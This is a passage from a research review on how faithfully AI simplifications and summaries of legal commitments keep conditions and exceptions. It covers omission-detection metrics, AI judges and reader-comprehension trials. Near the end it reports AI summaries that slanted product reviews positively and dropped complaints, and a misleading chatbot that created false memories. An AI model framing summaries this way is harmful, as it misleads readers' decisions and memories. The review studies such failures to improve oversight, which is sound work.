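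Dropping a condition or an exception from any commitment makes the duty broader than the source supports, and a test of faithfulness can detect that. Dropping part of what the duty requires makes it weaker, which only the reverse test can detect, by checking whether the simplification entails the source. But almost every summary fails the reverse test, including good ones, because summaries are supposed to leave things out.

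Existing tools are also imperfect, particularly on long documents. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested six of them, including three that use entailment, on summaries of science fiction stories, computer science papers and judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They had GPT-4o rewrite each summary in seven ways meant to keep it factually correct, such as using shorter sentences, synonyms or logically equivalent negations. A dependable tool would score the original and rewritten summaries about the same, but all six tools' scores changed for at least some of the rewrites. AlignScore's scores dropped sharply when GPT-4o paraphrased summaries of the court judgments. MiniCheck was much steadier but handled negations poorly, and these are common in legal texts ("may not deploy unless" means much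 the same as "may deploy only if"). People did not check that every rewrite was correct, so some of the lower scores may have been justified.

Most of these tools cannot process a long document at once, so the researchers retrieved the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence, had the tool score the summary sentence against each of them, and kept the highest score. AlignScore gave the original court summaries an average of 0.36 when it had only the retrieved sentences, and gave the same summaries 0.64 when it also had two sentences on either side. A low score may therefore mean only that the tool lacked context.

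Keeping only the highest score is risky when an exception is far from the rule. SB 53 puts the duty to publish in one subdivision and the power to redact documents four subdivisions later. The first passage strongly supports the sentence "Large developers must publish the whole of the modified framework." The second passage limits that duty, but a low score there would not affect the result.

### Question answering

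Another method uses software to write questions about one text and answer them from the other. In QuestEval, for instance, some questions are based on the source, and a model tries to answer them from the simplification. Asking "What must the developer publish besides the framework?" would reveal that version B leaves out the justification, but asking "How soon must the developer publish?" would not, since both versions answer it well enough.

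The method can therefore find only the omissions that the questions cover. If a lawyer wrote the questions as borderline cases, such as the developer that corrects a misspelt name, the method would be close to the same-decision test. Nothing makes an automatic question generator favour such cases. A related measure called Coverage blanks out words in the source and tests whether a language model can restore them with help from the simplification. It has a similar weakness, because restoring "framework" counts as much as restoring "material".

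### Atomic claims in both directions

Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, developed a more detailed check at Google. An AI model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, breaks the original into atomic claims, the smallest pieces that it can check on their own, and looks for a matching passage in the simplification for each one. It also lists any claim in the simplification that has no match in the original. It then classifies what went wrong:

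| Category | Error | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Information loss | Whole claim missing | 2 |
| Information loss | Specificity lost | 1 |
| Information loss | Nuance or connotation lost | 2 |
| Information gain | Unfactual addition | 4 |
| Information gain | Off-topic addition | 1 |
| Distortion | Loss of factuality | 4 |
| Distortion | Significant loss of fidelity | 3 |
| Distortion | Minor loss of fidelity | 1 |

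The error score is the sum of the weights divided by 10. Losses and distortions count against completeness, and additions and distortions count against entailment. Applied by hand to the two versions of the SB 53 clause, the check gives this result:

| Claim in the Act | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| The duty falls on large frontier developers | kept | kept |
| It applies after a material modification to the frontier AI framework | "safety framework", specificity lost: 1 | no "material", specificity lost: 1 |
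| The developer must publish the modified framework | kept | kept |
| It must do so clearly and conspicuously | "prominently", minor loss of fidelity: 1 | kept |
| It must publish a justification | kept | missing: 2 |
| It has 30 days | "a month", specificity lost: 1 | kept |
| **Sum, and score after division by 10** | **3, or 0.3** | **3, or 0.3** |

The two versions score the same, but version B would let a developer weaken its framework without explanation, while version A would at worst allow a day's delay. The table's rows are more useful than the total because an overseer who read them would immediately notice that version B omits the justification.

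The total also depends on how the checker divides and labels the claims. If "The modification must be material" were a separate claim, version B would lose a whole claim instead of some specificity, and its score would be 0.4. The law firm's phrase "brief justification" raises the same problem. One checker could label "brief" an unfactual addition (weight 4), and another could label it a minor loss of fidelity (weight 1). Under the first label, adding "brief" counts twice as much as leaving out the justification.

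Guidroz and colleagues set the weights by their own judgement of how severe each error was. They intended the system for general reading on the web, where an invented fact is probably worse than a missing one. They also used the weights to improve their simplifier's instructions over 824 rounds, ranking each set of instructions by its average readability score, from 1 to 10, minus its average error score. Each missing claim lowers the result by 0.2, so a one-point gain in readability offsets five missing claims. The texts they used for this averaged only 62 words, so five claims could be a large part of one. An office that wanted a simplifier for commitments could keep the procedure but would need different weights, which should make a lost threshold or exception count far more than a lost synonym.

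### Why law students would not call two sentences equivalent

Researchers can ask people with legal training to score simplifications and then train a model to predict the scores, instead of setting weights in advance. Beauchemin and colleagues did this with a dataset called FrJUDGE and a metric called JUDGEBERT. FrJUDGE contains 297 difficult passages from French-language insurance forms used in Quebec, each with a simplification by GPT-4 Turbo. Five law students scored how well each simplification conveyed the legal details and exceptions without misrepresenting the law.

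The scale runs from 1 to 10. A student first put the simplification in one of three brackets: accurate (7 to 10), imprecise (2 to 6) or off-track (1). The student then started from the bracket's top score and took off a point for each hallucination, omission, factual confusion or inconsistent use of a term. Version B of the SB 53 clause has two omissions, so it would get 8 if the student first judged it accurate and 4 if the student first judged it imprecise.

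Even a 10 means only that the legal meaning "tends to be preserved". Most of the students were reluctant to call two sentences equivalent, and the researchers also saw a legal risk in claiming that a simplification preserved the meaning perfectly. This caution seems sensible because a clause's meaning can depend on definitions elsewhere in the contract, earlier court decisions and the facts of a dispute, and the students had only the isolated passages.

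They also disagreed a great deal. They gave the same score about 26% of the time, and a standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, came to 0.10. Two of the five were consistently stricter than the rest. The researchers averaged the five scores and compared the averages with several automatic metrics:

| Metric | How it works | Correlation with the students' scores |
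|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | embeddings, word by word | 0.46 |
| LENS | model trained to rate simplifications | 0.38 |
| Coverage | filling in blanked-out words | 0.19 |
| MeaningBERT | model trained to rate everyday meaning | 0.17 |
| SBERT | embeddings of whole sentences | 0.13 |
| QuestEval | question answering | −0.05 |
| JUDGEBERT | model trained on FrJUDGE | 0.74 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the metric's scores rose and fell exactly with the students', and 0 would mean no linear relationship. QuestEval looks promising in theory but was useless here. Most of these metrics rely on English-language models, and the texts were French, so they might do better on English contracts. When the metrics erred, several tended to score too high. BERTScore, for example, gave a higher score than the students on 82% of the test pairs. Scores that are too high are more dangerous for oversight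 than scores that are too low, because they let bad simplifications through.

Beauchemin and colleagues also ran two sanity checks. A metric should score two identical sentences at least 99% and two unrelated sentences at most 1%. To make the second check harder, they paired sentences from Quebec's automobile insurance law with sentences from its road safety code, which uses similar vocabulary but covers different content. BERTScore passed the first check every time, but all the existing metrics almost always failed the second. JUDGEBERT failed both until the researchers added 594 identical and unrelated pairs to its training data. It then passed both every time.

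The researchers report a correlation of 0.97 for this improved version, but that test also included identical and unrelated pairs, which are easy to tell apart. BERTScore's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.94 on the same test, so the 0.74 is a better guide to how JUDGEBERT performs on real simplifications. JUDGEBERT still only predicts the average judgment of five law students about short passages from insurance forms, and the researchers did not test it on any other kind of document.

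### Trees that keep exceptions in view

A score can't tell an overseer which exception has disappeared. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Statute to Control Flow*, propose a more explicit representation, the span-grounded deontic tree. "Deontic" means concerned with duties and permissions, and "span-grounded" means that every part of the tree points to exact words in the source. The tree divides a provision into branches, and each branch has four parts:

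- an anchor, the words that create the rule, such as "shall publish"
- a modality, such as obligation, prohibition or permission
- conditions, joined by "and" or "or"
- effects, meaning what follows if the conditions hold

If a rule has an exception, the exception gets its own branch, and the general branch must contain an exclusion stating that the branch applies only when the exception does not. A tree without these parts is visibly incomplete, whereas a sentence that has lost its exception can still look complete.

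SB 53 has a suitable example in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An exception protects statements that a developer makes in good faith, provided they are also reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a summary reads, "Frontier developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk." The two trees would look roughly like this:

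| Part of the tree | Act | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| General branch: modality | prohibition | prohibition |
| General branch: conditions | a frontier developer; a materially false or misleading statement; about catastrophic risk | the same |
| General branch: exclusion | good faith **and** reasonable | none |
| General branch: effect | the developer must not make the statement | the same |
| Exception branch | if good faith **and** reasonable, the prohibition does not apply | none |

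A program that compared the trees would report that the exclusion and the second branch had no counterpart in the summary, and could show the overseer the words of the Act that were left out. It could also catch a subtler error if the summary added "except for honest mistakes". The summary's tree would then have a condition of good faith but none of reasonableness, so a developer with a sincere but careless belief would seem to be exempt.

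The difficulty is getting the trees right. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called NormBench, with 2,290 items from Chinese law, American tax rules, the EU's data protection regulation and corporate policies. Six people with legal training checked and corrected trees that an AI model had drafted, which took about 232 hours. In a sample of 200 drafts, only 40% needed no structural correction. The researchers then tested how well models produced the trees on their own. In this table, 1 is a perfect score:

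| Task | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and labelling the right words | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Connecting the parts correctly | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Recovering exceptions in passages that have them | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The models often found the relevant words but attached them to the wrong rule. Exceptions to exceptions were even harder, and GPT-5.2's score for connections fell from 0.22 in passages without exceptions to 0.07 in passages with nested exceptions. The scoring is strict, and many of the wrong trees were close to correct, so a person could probably fix them faster than draw new ones. These models date from late 2025, and stronger models released since then may do better.

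NormBench does not test comparing a law with its simplification, but in a similar experiment Chen and colleagues gave models 500 Chinese provisions and their official English translations, which ought to produce the same tree. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored only 0.38 for agreement between its two trees. At this level of accuracy, automatically comparing a statute with a faithful paraphrase would produce many false alarms. For now, the trees seem most practical for a few important clauses, with a lawyer checking both trees for each clause.

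### A guarantee about important sentences

The methods so far examine a simplification after someone has written it. Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, instead control how much a summary may lose in the first place. Their summary consists of sentences copied from the source, so it shortens a document but does not put it in plainer words. The method works as follows:

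1. People mark the important sentences in a set of *n* earlier documents, the calibration set.
2. An AI model gives every sentence in them a score for importance.
3. For each document, software finds the highest cut-off score that would still keep at least a chosen share, β, of the important sentences.
4. The software sorts these cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes the one in position α(*n* + 1), rounded down, where α is the failure rate that the user will accept.
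5. In a new document, it keeps every sentence that scores at or above this cut-off.

If *y* is the summary, *y*\* the set of important sentences and *B* the share of them that the summary keeps, the guarantee is:

P[*B*(*y*; *y*\*) ≥ β] ≥ 1 − α

In words, the summary keeps at least the share β of the important sentences with a probability of at least 1 − α. Suppose a user has 100 calibration documents and accepts a 10% failure rate. The software ranks the highest workable cut-off for each document and uses the tenth-lowest. The new document's own highest workable cut-off is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 positions among the others. The summary fails only if that cut-off is below the tenth-lowest, which has a chance of 10 in 101, or just under 10%. The guarantee holds even if the AI model's scores are bad, but the summary will then be longer because the software has to keep more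 sentences.

Just asking a model to keep the important content worked much worse. When Kuwahara and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to retain a set share of the important information in transcripts of company earnings calls, it did so in only 55% to 70% of summaries, short of the 80% target. Their own method met its targets but shortened the text less. With α at 0.2, β at 0.8 and scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash, it removed 37% of the sentences in the earnings calls, although people had marked only about 10% as important. A second model can then rewrite the extract to be shorter and more fluent. Extracting and then rewriting kept more of the important content than direct prompting did, but the method's guarantee does not cover the rewriting.

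The guarantee depends on the labels in step 1. If the people who label the documents mark duties as important but overlook exceptions, the software can drop every exception and still meet its target. Kuwahara and colleagues acknowledge that a doctor and a hospital administrator would mark different sentences in the same notes, and suggest that each could calibrate the method separately. An investigator and a legislator could do the same with safety frameworks. With β at 0.8, the software may also drop two important sentences out of ten, and the guarantee gives all ten equal weight. An overseer who needs every exception kept would have to set β to 1 and accept a longer summary.

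The new document must also be one that could just as well have been in the calibration set. This condition would be hard to meet for safety frameworks. Kuwahara and colleagues got comparable results with as few as 50 labelled documents, but Zhu's whole collection has only 43 versions, and successive versions from one developer are not independent examples. If a developer rewrites a framework to weaken it, the new version may also be unlike the earlier ones, and that version most needs a careful summary.

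### AI judges and missing content

Many organisations now use an AI judge, a language model that checks the simplification against the source and reports problems. Judges are cheap to run and handle plain wording better than the older metrics. They are weakest at detecting omissions, which are also the most common error in several kinds of AI summary.

Fox and colleagues tested how well judges detect changes in meaning, using notes of medical consultations. For each note they had checked against its transcript, they made a flawed copy by removing, adding or altering one fact. They tested eight judge designs, which differed in whether the instructions mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. When the flawed copy contained added or altered content, the judges rated it below the correct note in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting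 ties as half. For omissions, the figure was only 50% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

In practice, a judge has no correct copy to compare a note with. The most accurate of the eight designs flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission, but it also flagged 6.5% of the complete ones. Asking a yes-or-no question about completeness raised detection to about 40%, but the judge then also rejected about 32% of the complete notes, so it was no better at telling the two apart. Better wording, repeated votes and automatic improvement of the prompt did not solve the problem either.

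It helped to break the question "Is anything missing?" into smaller ones. The judge first lists the facts in the transcript and then checks whether each one is in the note, which is the completeness half of the atomic-claim method. One version, which calls the model separately for each stage, caught 24.6% of the omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. A single-call version caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost. Both versions still missed most omissions, and they failed when the note mentioned the removed fact elsewhere. Legal texts often repeat a rule this way, for example in a heading or an introduction, so a summary might keep the general mention and lose the operative one.

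The eight basic designs ran on a single GPT-family model with no time to reason before answering, to match the budgets that companies usually set. A Gemini-family model did somewhat better on single notes, catching about 20% of omissions with few false alarms, but it was also much better at detecting added or altered content than omissions. A judge with more time to reason might narrow that gap. Consultations are also shorter than safety frameworks. Fox and colleagues' lists had around 25 to 33 core facts each, while a safety framework could easily have hundreds of claims, which would increase both the cost and the opportunities for error.

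Other researchers have found the same weakness outside medicine. *AbsenceBench* (Fox and colleagues, 2025) gave models both an original document and an edited copy. The models were very good at identifying insertions, but their scores dropped by an average of 56.9% on omissions. A likely reason is that language models work by relating pieces of text to one another, and a gap contains no text to relate to. Marking the gaps with placeholders improved the results, but someone checking a real summary does not know where the gaps are.

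*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) avoids this problem by changing the source instead of searching the summary. It replaces one fact in the source with a plausible alternative and measures how much less likely the same summary becomes under a language model. For example, a researcher could change "30 days" in SB 53 to "90 days". Version B states the original deadline, so it should become much less likely. A summary without any deadline should be about as likely as before, which indicates that the deadline is missing. Someone still has to choose which facts to change, and the method requires access to a model's internal probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

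All these methods also need a way to decide which omissions matter. When two advanced models graded the importance of the same medical details without guidance, they agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). In a separate run, two graders with a written guide to severity reached 0.66. A regulator could write such a guide for commitments, ranking omitted thresholds, exceptions and deadlines as the most serious.

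Lin and colleagues' tool, OmitEHR, learned which sentences of a patient's record clinicians included in their own summaries before AI tools were common. It flags similar sentences that an AI summary leaves out. In a review of 25 hospital admissions, clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 significant omissions per summary among those it flagged, compared with 3.3 for a more expensive system built on a large language model. This method would be harder to apply to safety frameworks, because hospitals have thousands of old summaries to train a tool on, while regulators have very few written by people who read the frameworks carefully. Law firms' accounts of SB 53 usually omit "clearly and conspicuously", so a tool trained on them would usually not flag that omission.

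## Do readers of AI simplifications understand more, and can they tell what they missed?

People who read AI simplifications usually answer a few more questions correctly than people who read harder versions, and they feel more confident. But most of the questions were about the main point, and a reader can know the main point of a commitment without knowing its conditions or exceptions. Researchers have hardly tested whether readers notice what a simplification leaves out. Related experiments suggest that an easy text makes people less inclined to check.

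### Google's trial with 4,563 readers

Guidroz and colleagues, the Google team that also built the atomic-claim check, ran the largest experiment. They chose 31 short texts from six subject areas and had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small and fast model from 2024, simplify them. For each text, they wrote two five-option multiple-choice questions from the original without seeing the simplification, so the test could in principle reveal lost content.

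The researchers recruited 4,563 adults whose main language was English and excluded anyone with a background in the subject they would read about. They then randomly assigned each person to one of six groups:

| | Original only | Simplification only | Both texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text stays visible during the questions | group 1 | group 2 | group 3 |
| Text disappears before the questions | group 4 | group 5 | group 6 |

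When the text stayed visible, people who read the original answered 44.3% of the questions correctly, and people who read the simplification answered 48.2% correctly. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 1.6 to 6.3 points. Accuracy fell by up to about nine points for both versions when the text was taken away, but the gain was still about four points. Guessing would give a score of 20%, so both groups learned something, but readers of the simplifications still got more than half of the questions wrong.

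The gain varied a great deal by subject:

| Subject | Texts | Participants | Gain in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical articles | 5 | 783 | 14.6 |
| Finance | 7 | 772 | 5.5 |
| Aerospace and computer science | 4 | 817 | 3.8 |
| Law | 5 | 806 | 3.5 |
| Biology, and literature and philosophy | 10 | 1,635 | about −2 on average |

The last figure is a rough calculation from the other gains and the overall result. By the same arithmetic, the overall gain without the biomedical texts would have been just under two points. The participant counts in the table add up to 4,813, more than the number of people in the study, presumably because some people answered questions on more than one subject.

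Each person answered ten legal questions, so a gain of 3.5 points amounts to about one more correct answer for every three readers. Guidroz and colleagues call this gain significant, but they show its confidence interval only as a bar on a chart. The biomedical group was almost the same size and also answered ten questions each, and its interval ran from 8.7 to 20.6 points, about six either way. If the legal interval is similarly wide, it runs from roughly −2.5 to 9.5 points, so the true effect on these legal texts could well be zero.

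The questions with the largest gains suggest why simplification helped more with medical texts than with legal ones. One biomedical text described a lung disease with "diffuse interstitial fibrosis". The simplification explained fibrosis as scarring, and the correct answer to one question was that lung tissue is destroyed and "scarring develops". Accuracy on that question rose by 38 points. The next two largest gains, 28 points each, also came from questions where the simplification had replaced a technical phrase with everyday words close to those in the correct answer. Legal texts have fewer words like "fibrosis" and more often use familiar words for unfamiliar ideas. Masson and Waldron found that such ideas stay difficult even in simpler wording.

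The groups that had both texts are the most relevant to an overseer who wants to check a simplification against its source. Their setup also resembles the use that the researchers recommend, in which someone highlights a hard passage on a web page and reads the simplification beside it. But Guidroz and colleagues only chart these groups' results in a supplement, and don't state or discuss the figures. The main reported gain therefore comes from people who had only the simplification, which is riskier than the recommended use.

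### What the legal questions asked

Three of the five legal texts came from Wikipedia articles about legal doctrines. The fourth was a set of safety warnings from a California real estate form, and the fifth was the closing clause of a sample rental contract.

One of the Wikipedia texts explains the parol evidence rule, which limits the evidence people can use in a contract dispute. If they have put their agreement in final written form, they can't later rely on what they said during negotiations to change its terms.

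| | Wording |
|---|---|
| Original | the rule restricts "parties who have reduced their agreement to a final written document" |
| Simplification | the rule restricts "people who have a written agreement" |
| Question | What does the rule prevent people from doing? |
| Correct answer | "Introducing evidence that contradicts a written contract" |

The simplification omits the word "final". Suppose two businesses write down provisional terms, keep negotiating by telephone and later disagree about what they promised. A careful reader of the original would ask whether the document was final, while a reader of the simplification would probably conclude that the telephone calls don't count. Both would answer the question correctly, because it tests the gist of the rule and its correct answer also leaves out the condition that the document be final. The second question about this text asks only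 what the rule is, so it would not reveal the difference either.

Another text describes estoppel, a doctrine that stops people from asserting certain things in court. The original first presents it as a rule about facts that someone has already settled, then warns that this "may be an oversimplification", since some estoppels stop people from claiming rights. Gemini kept the warning, but the question did not test it. The correct answer to "what is estoppel?" was "A rule that prevents someone from saying something that was already decided", the description that the warning qualifies. A reader who ignored the warning would do as well on this question as one who understood it, and possibly better.

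Only the rental clause is a commitment by the people who sign it. In the original, tenants agree to fulfil their obligations "in every respect", while in the simplification they "agree to do what they are supposed to do". The original makes it clearer whether paying the rent two days late breaks the agreement. One of the questions is about tenants' responsibilities under the contract, and the correct answer is that they are responsible for understanding the agreement.

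These weaknesses affect both groups of readers, so they don't make the comparison unfair, but they do limit what we can conclude from a correct answer. If a simplification drops an exception that no question covers, the trial measures the benefit of the easier wording but not the lost exception. On some questions, people did worse with the simplification, and Guidroz and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to chance or a distortion in the text.

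The researchers also shortened the texts, after noticing in a pilot that long ones could turn the task from comprehension into searching for information. This made the test of comprehension cleaner, but it left out searching a long document for the clause that applies, which is a large part of an overseer's work. Participants had little reason to be thorough, since survey platforms pay people who finish quickly as much as people who take care. Readers who needed to understand a text for their job might gain more from a simplification, or they might understand the original well enough without one.

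### More confident, but how much too confident?

After each question, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale from "very unconfident" (−2) to "very confident" (2). People given simplifications averaged 0.24 points higher than people given the originals. They also rated the task 0.33 points easier on a similar scale.

The gains in confidence and accuracy can't be compared directly, because nobody knows how much certainty one step on the confidence scale represents. Average confidence rose by 0.24 steps, as it would if 24 answers in every 100 moved up one step, while only about four more in every 100 were correct. If a step from "somewhat" to "very" confident means feeling 15 percentage points more certain of being right, the average rise is 0.24 × 15, or 3.6 points, which is close to the gain in accuracy. If a step means 30 points, the rise is 7.2 points, and nearly half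 of it is not matched by better accuracy. We can't tell from the trial which figure is right. Asking people to state the chance that each answer was correct would have put confidence and accuracy on the same scale.

Confidence rose significantly for biology and for literature and philosophy, the two subjects where average accuracy seems not to have risen. Some readers of those texts probably felt surer without knowing more. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that higher confidence is not a good proxy for better comprehension.

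An average also can't show whether readers notice that something is missing. Testing that would require looking at how confident readers were when they wrongly answered questions whose answers the simplification had dropped. They might check the original if they were unsure, but would have no reason to if they were as confident as everyone else. The paper does not report this analysis, although the trial collected the ratings needed for it.

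### AI summaries of court opinions

*Translating Legalese* (Ash, Kesari and colleagues, 2023) tested AI summaries of 15 prominent US Supreme Court decisions on subjects such as abortion, trade unions and police searches. GPT-4 summarised the facts and the syllabus (the official summary at the front of an opinion), then rewrote the result for readers with about seven years of schooling. In July 2023, 120 people each read about five cases, with each case presented as either the GPT-4 version or a short summary by legal professionals from Justia, a legal information website.

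The first question was which area of law the case concerned. People answered correctly 96% of the time, and the version they read made no difference. The second question was which way the court had decided, such as for or against unions. Readers of the GPT-4 summaries were right about 80% of the time, compared with an average of 74% across both groups. They also found the summaries clearer, and people without a college degree favoured them most strongly.

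This is good evidence that many people learn more from an easy summary than from a difficult one. The Justia summaries were about as hard to read as university-level prose, so the experiment compared two levels of difficulty as well as two kinds of writer. *Generating the Past* reports a similar advantage on a different subject. In the first of its two experiments (2025), which had 193 participants, people who read an AI summary of the 1919 Seattle General Strike answered more factual questions correctly than people who read a human-written one.

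However, which side won is the easiest part of a ruling to preserve. In *Dobbs v. Jackson* (2022), the court upheld a Mississippi law on abortion. According to GPT-4's longer summary, the law banned abortions after 15 weeks "except in cases of medical emergencies or severe fetal abnormalities". The simple version opens with the statement that the law "banned most abortions after 15 weeks". "Most" is accurate, and a reader could easily answer the question about which side won, but could not learn from that sentence whether the law allowed an abortion in a medical emergency at 16 weeks.

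A legal professional who knew the cases had read every summary and judged them faithful. Ash and colleagues still acknowledge a trade-off between simplicity and fidelity. Their example is a simple summary of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against school segregation, which left out the evidence of psychological harm.

Their prompts also told GPT-4 to persuade the reader to agree with the court. They added this because earlier drafts had sometimes introduced counterarguments, and they wanted the summaries to present the court's own reasoning. The instruction probably made the outcome easier to identify. It would be a poor instruction for summarizing a company's safety framework for a regulator, who is looking for weaknesses in the reasoning.

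### Consent forms that readers rated but did not have to use

Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026) used newer models in *Optimization of University Counseling Consent Forms With Large Language Models*. They had GPT-5 and Grok-4 rewrite each of 33 Chinese consent forms for psychological counselling, 32 from universities and one from a professional body. Consent forms contain commitments, such as when a counsellor will and will not keep a conversation confidential.

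| Measure | Original | GPT-5 | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of understanding, rated by volunteers, out of 5 | 2.93 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| All six volunteer ratings together, out of 30 | 19.02 | 22.33 | 22.05 |
| Content quality, rated by experts, out of 100 | 45.33 | 52.54 | 55.49 |
| Average length in characters | 1,118 | 1,206 | 1,670 |

The ten volunteers rated how easy the forms were to understand and how clear, trustworthy, friendly, professional and acceptable they seemed. The paper calls these scores "reading comprehension", but the volunteers never answered questions about what the forms meant. Their ratings are closer to the confidence scores in the Google trial than to its accuracy scores. A form might even seem clearer and friendlier because it omitted an exception to confidentiality.

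The experts' scores are also limited, because they didn't measure whether a rewrite agreed with the original. Five specialists checked each form for 20 elements that a good consent form should have, such as fees, crisis procedures and complaints, and gave points if an element was present, specific and practical. The prompt asked the models to add missing information as well as preserve what was there, so a rewrite could score higher by adding terms that the university had never adopted.

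Suppose a university's form doesn't mention cancellation, and the rewritten form lets students cancel without charge up to 24 hours before an appointment. The experts would rightly consider the rewritten form more complete. But the university might still bill a student who relied on the new rule, as Jake Moffatt relied on a refund rule that Air Canada did not have. The rewrites could be useful drafts for a university to check and adopt, but it is hard to judge from these scores how well they simplify the existing forms.

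*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a review of AI in surgical consent, also found several studies that reported more readable documents but none that showed patients understood them better. In one study it describes, GPT-4 lowered the typical reading level of forms used at 15 academic medical centres from grade 13.9 to grade 8.9. In a Korean study of liver surgery forms, AI editing shortened the sentences, but reviewers rated the descriptions of risk lower than before.

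### Easy texts and the wish to ask an expert

Psychologists began studying how easy wording affects judgment before AI simplifications were common. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) describes an experiment in which non-experts read arguments for medical claims, written either with many technical terms or with familiar words for the same content. People who read the easy versions agreed with the claims more, trusted their own judgment more and had less desire to consult an expert. The researchers call this the easiness effect.

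The effect also occurs with real articles. For *When science becomes too easy*, Scharrer and other psychologists compared articles for general readers with articles for experts. Fradera's report on the study for the British Psychological Society gives the sample as 73 Germans with an average age of 34. According to Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*, the researchers suggest that a simplified account may create "the impression of having already obtained a fairly complete picture". *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, which reviews about a decade of this research, lists several experiments with similar results.

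An overseer could easily react in the same way. A board member who reads "The company tests every new model for dangerous capabilities before release" may feel able to judge the claim because the sentence is simple. But whether the tests would find a dangerous capability is a hard technical question. The unfamiliar names of tests and thresholds in the original document would have made that obvious, and the board member might then have asked an engineer.

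The comparison is limited because the participants had to decide whether a scientific claim was true, and understanding a paragraph about a medicine does not give anyone the background to do that. Someone who checks whether a company missed a deadline mainly needs to understand the rule, so some extra confidence is justified if the simplification kept the whole rule. The danger is that a simplification that left out part of the rule will be just as easy to read, and could make the reader just as confident.

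Easy wording also doesn't persuade everyone equally. Scharrer and colleagues tested 43 students who strongly believed that humans are the main cause of climate change. Each read four short texts, some supporting that belief and others contradicting it. The wording seemed to affect their judgment only when the text agreed with their belief. The researchers think people are reminded of how little they know both when a text is difficult and when its claim is unwelcome. If this holds more widely, a readable summary would most reassure an overseer who already trusts the company, but 43 students are too few to be sure. In earlier experiments, warning people that a topic was complex or controversial reduced the easiness effect without removing it.

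### Learning from chatbots

People also use AI to learn about a subject without starting from a particular document. According to *The summary that ate the caveat*, an article on omissions in AI summaries, a study of more than 10,000 people by Melumad and Yun (2025) found that those who learned from AI summaries gained shallower and less factual knowledge than those who went to the sources.

*More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes two experiments. In one, people researched a topic online with either ChatGPT or a search engine. The ChatGPT users reported less mental effort, but the search engine users appeared to engage with the material more deeply. In the other, undergraduates who studied with ChatGPT reported more engagement than a control group but scored lower on a test.

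The Google trial, in which the AI versions helped, tested a different task, which may explain why its results seem to conflict with these. Gemini was meant to keep everything in the short passage it rewrote, so readers still had to work through the whole text. A person who asks a chatbot about a topic gets only a selection of the information and skips the work of finding and comparing sources, and that work may be what helps people retain what they learn. An official who asks a chatbot "What does this company promise about testing?" is doing something closer to asking about a topic than to reading a paraphrase, so the better results for close paraphrases may not apply.

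### Different decisions and altered memories

An experiment at the University of California San Diego ran a test close to the same-decision test, using product reviews. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy*, 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries of them and said whether they would buy the product. Readers of the summaries said they would buy it 84% of the time, compared with 52% for readers of the originals.

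UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* attributes the difference to the positive framing that the models introduced. In ScienceBlog's example, the summary of a headlamp review praises the lamp's brightness but leaves out the stiff headband, the awkward charging port and the two stars the reviewer deducted. The question about buying detected the problem because the decision depended on the complaints. A comprehension test on the headlamp's main features would have missed it. Unlike commitments, reviews mix praise and criticism, which gives a model more room to shift the balance, so the gap could be much smaller for legal texts.

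Readers often don't open the source even when they can. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites earlier research in which people who saw an AI summary of search results were less likely to click on the links below it.

A faulty AI text can also change what people remember. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, the next day, examined how an AI-generated police report affected their memory of it. In a conference presentation, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), they reported that errors in such a report can distort memory and perceptions of the incident, and that actively reviewing the report partly protected against this.

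This research concerns people's memory of an incident, not their understanding of a document's terms. An overseer can always reread a safety framework, which isn't possible with an incident. The risk is probably greatest for someone who read the framework properly a year ago and uses an AI summary to refresh their memory before a meeting. If the summary drops an exception, that person might remember the framework without it.

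False information doesn't always make people overconfident. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* reports an experiment in which conversations with a misleading chatbot produced more false memories than any other condition. These participants were also the least confident in their memories, including the correct ones. A general loss of confidence might prompt an overseer to check the source, but it would not show them where the error was.

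### Trained overseers have not had their own trial

Nobody seems to have tested whether trained overseers can judge compliance from an AI simplification alone. The Google trial excluded people with relevant expertise, and most of the other experiments used students or members of the public. Experts might do better because they know which conditions such a rule usually has and can notice when one is missing. But they might do worse than expected if they assume the source contains the missing condition without checking.

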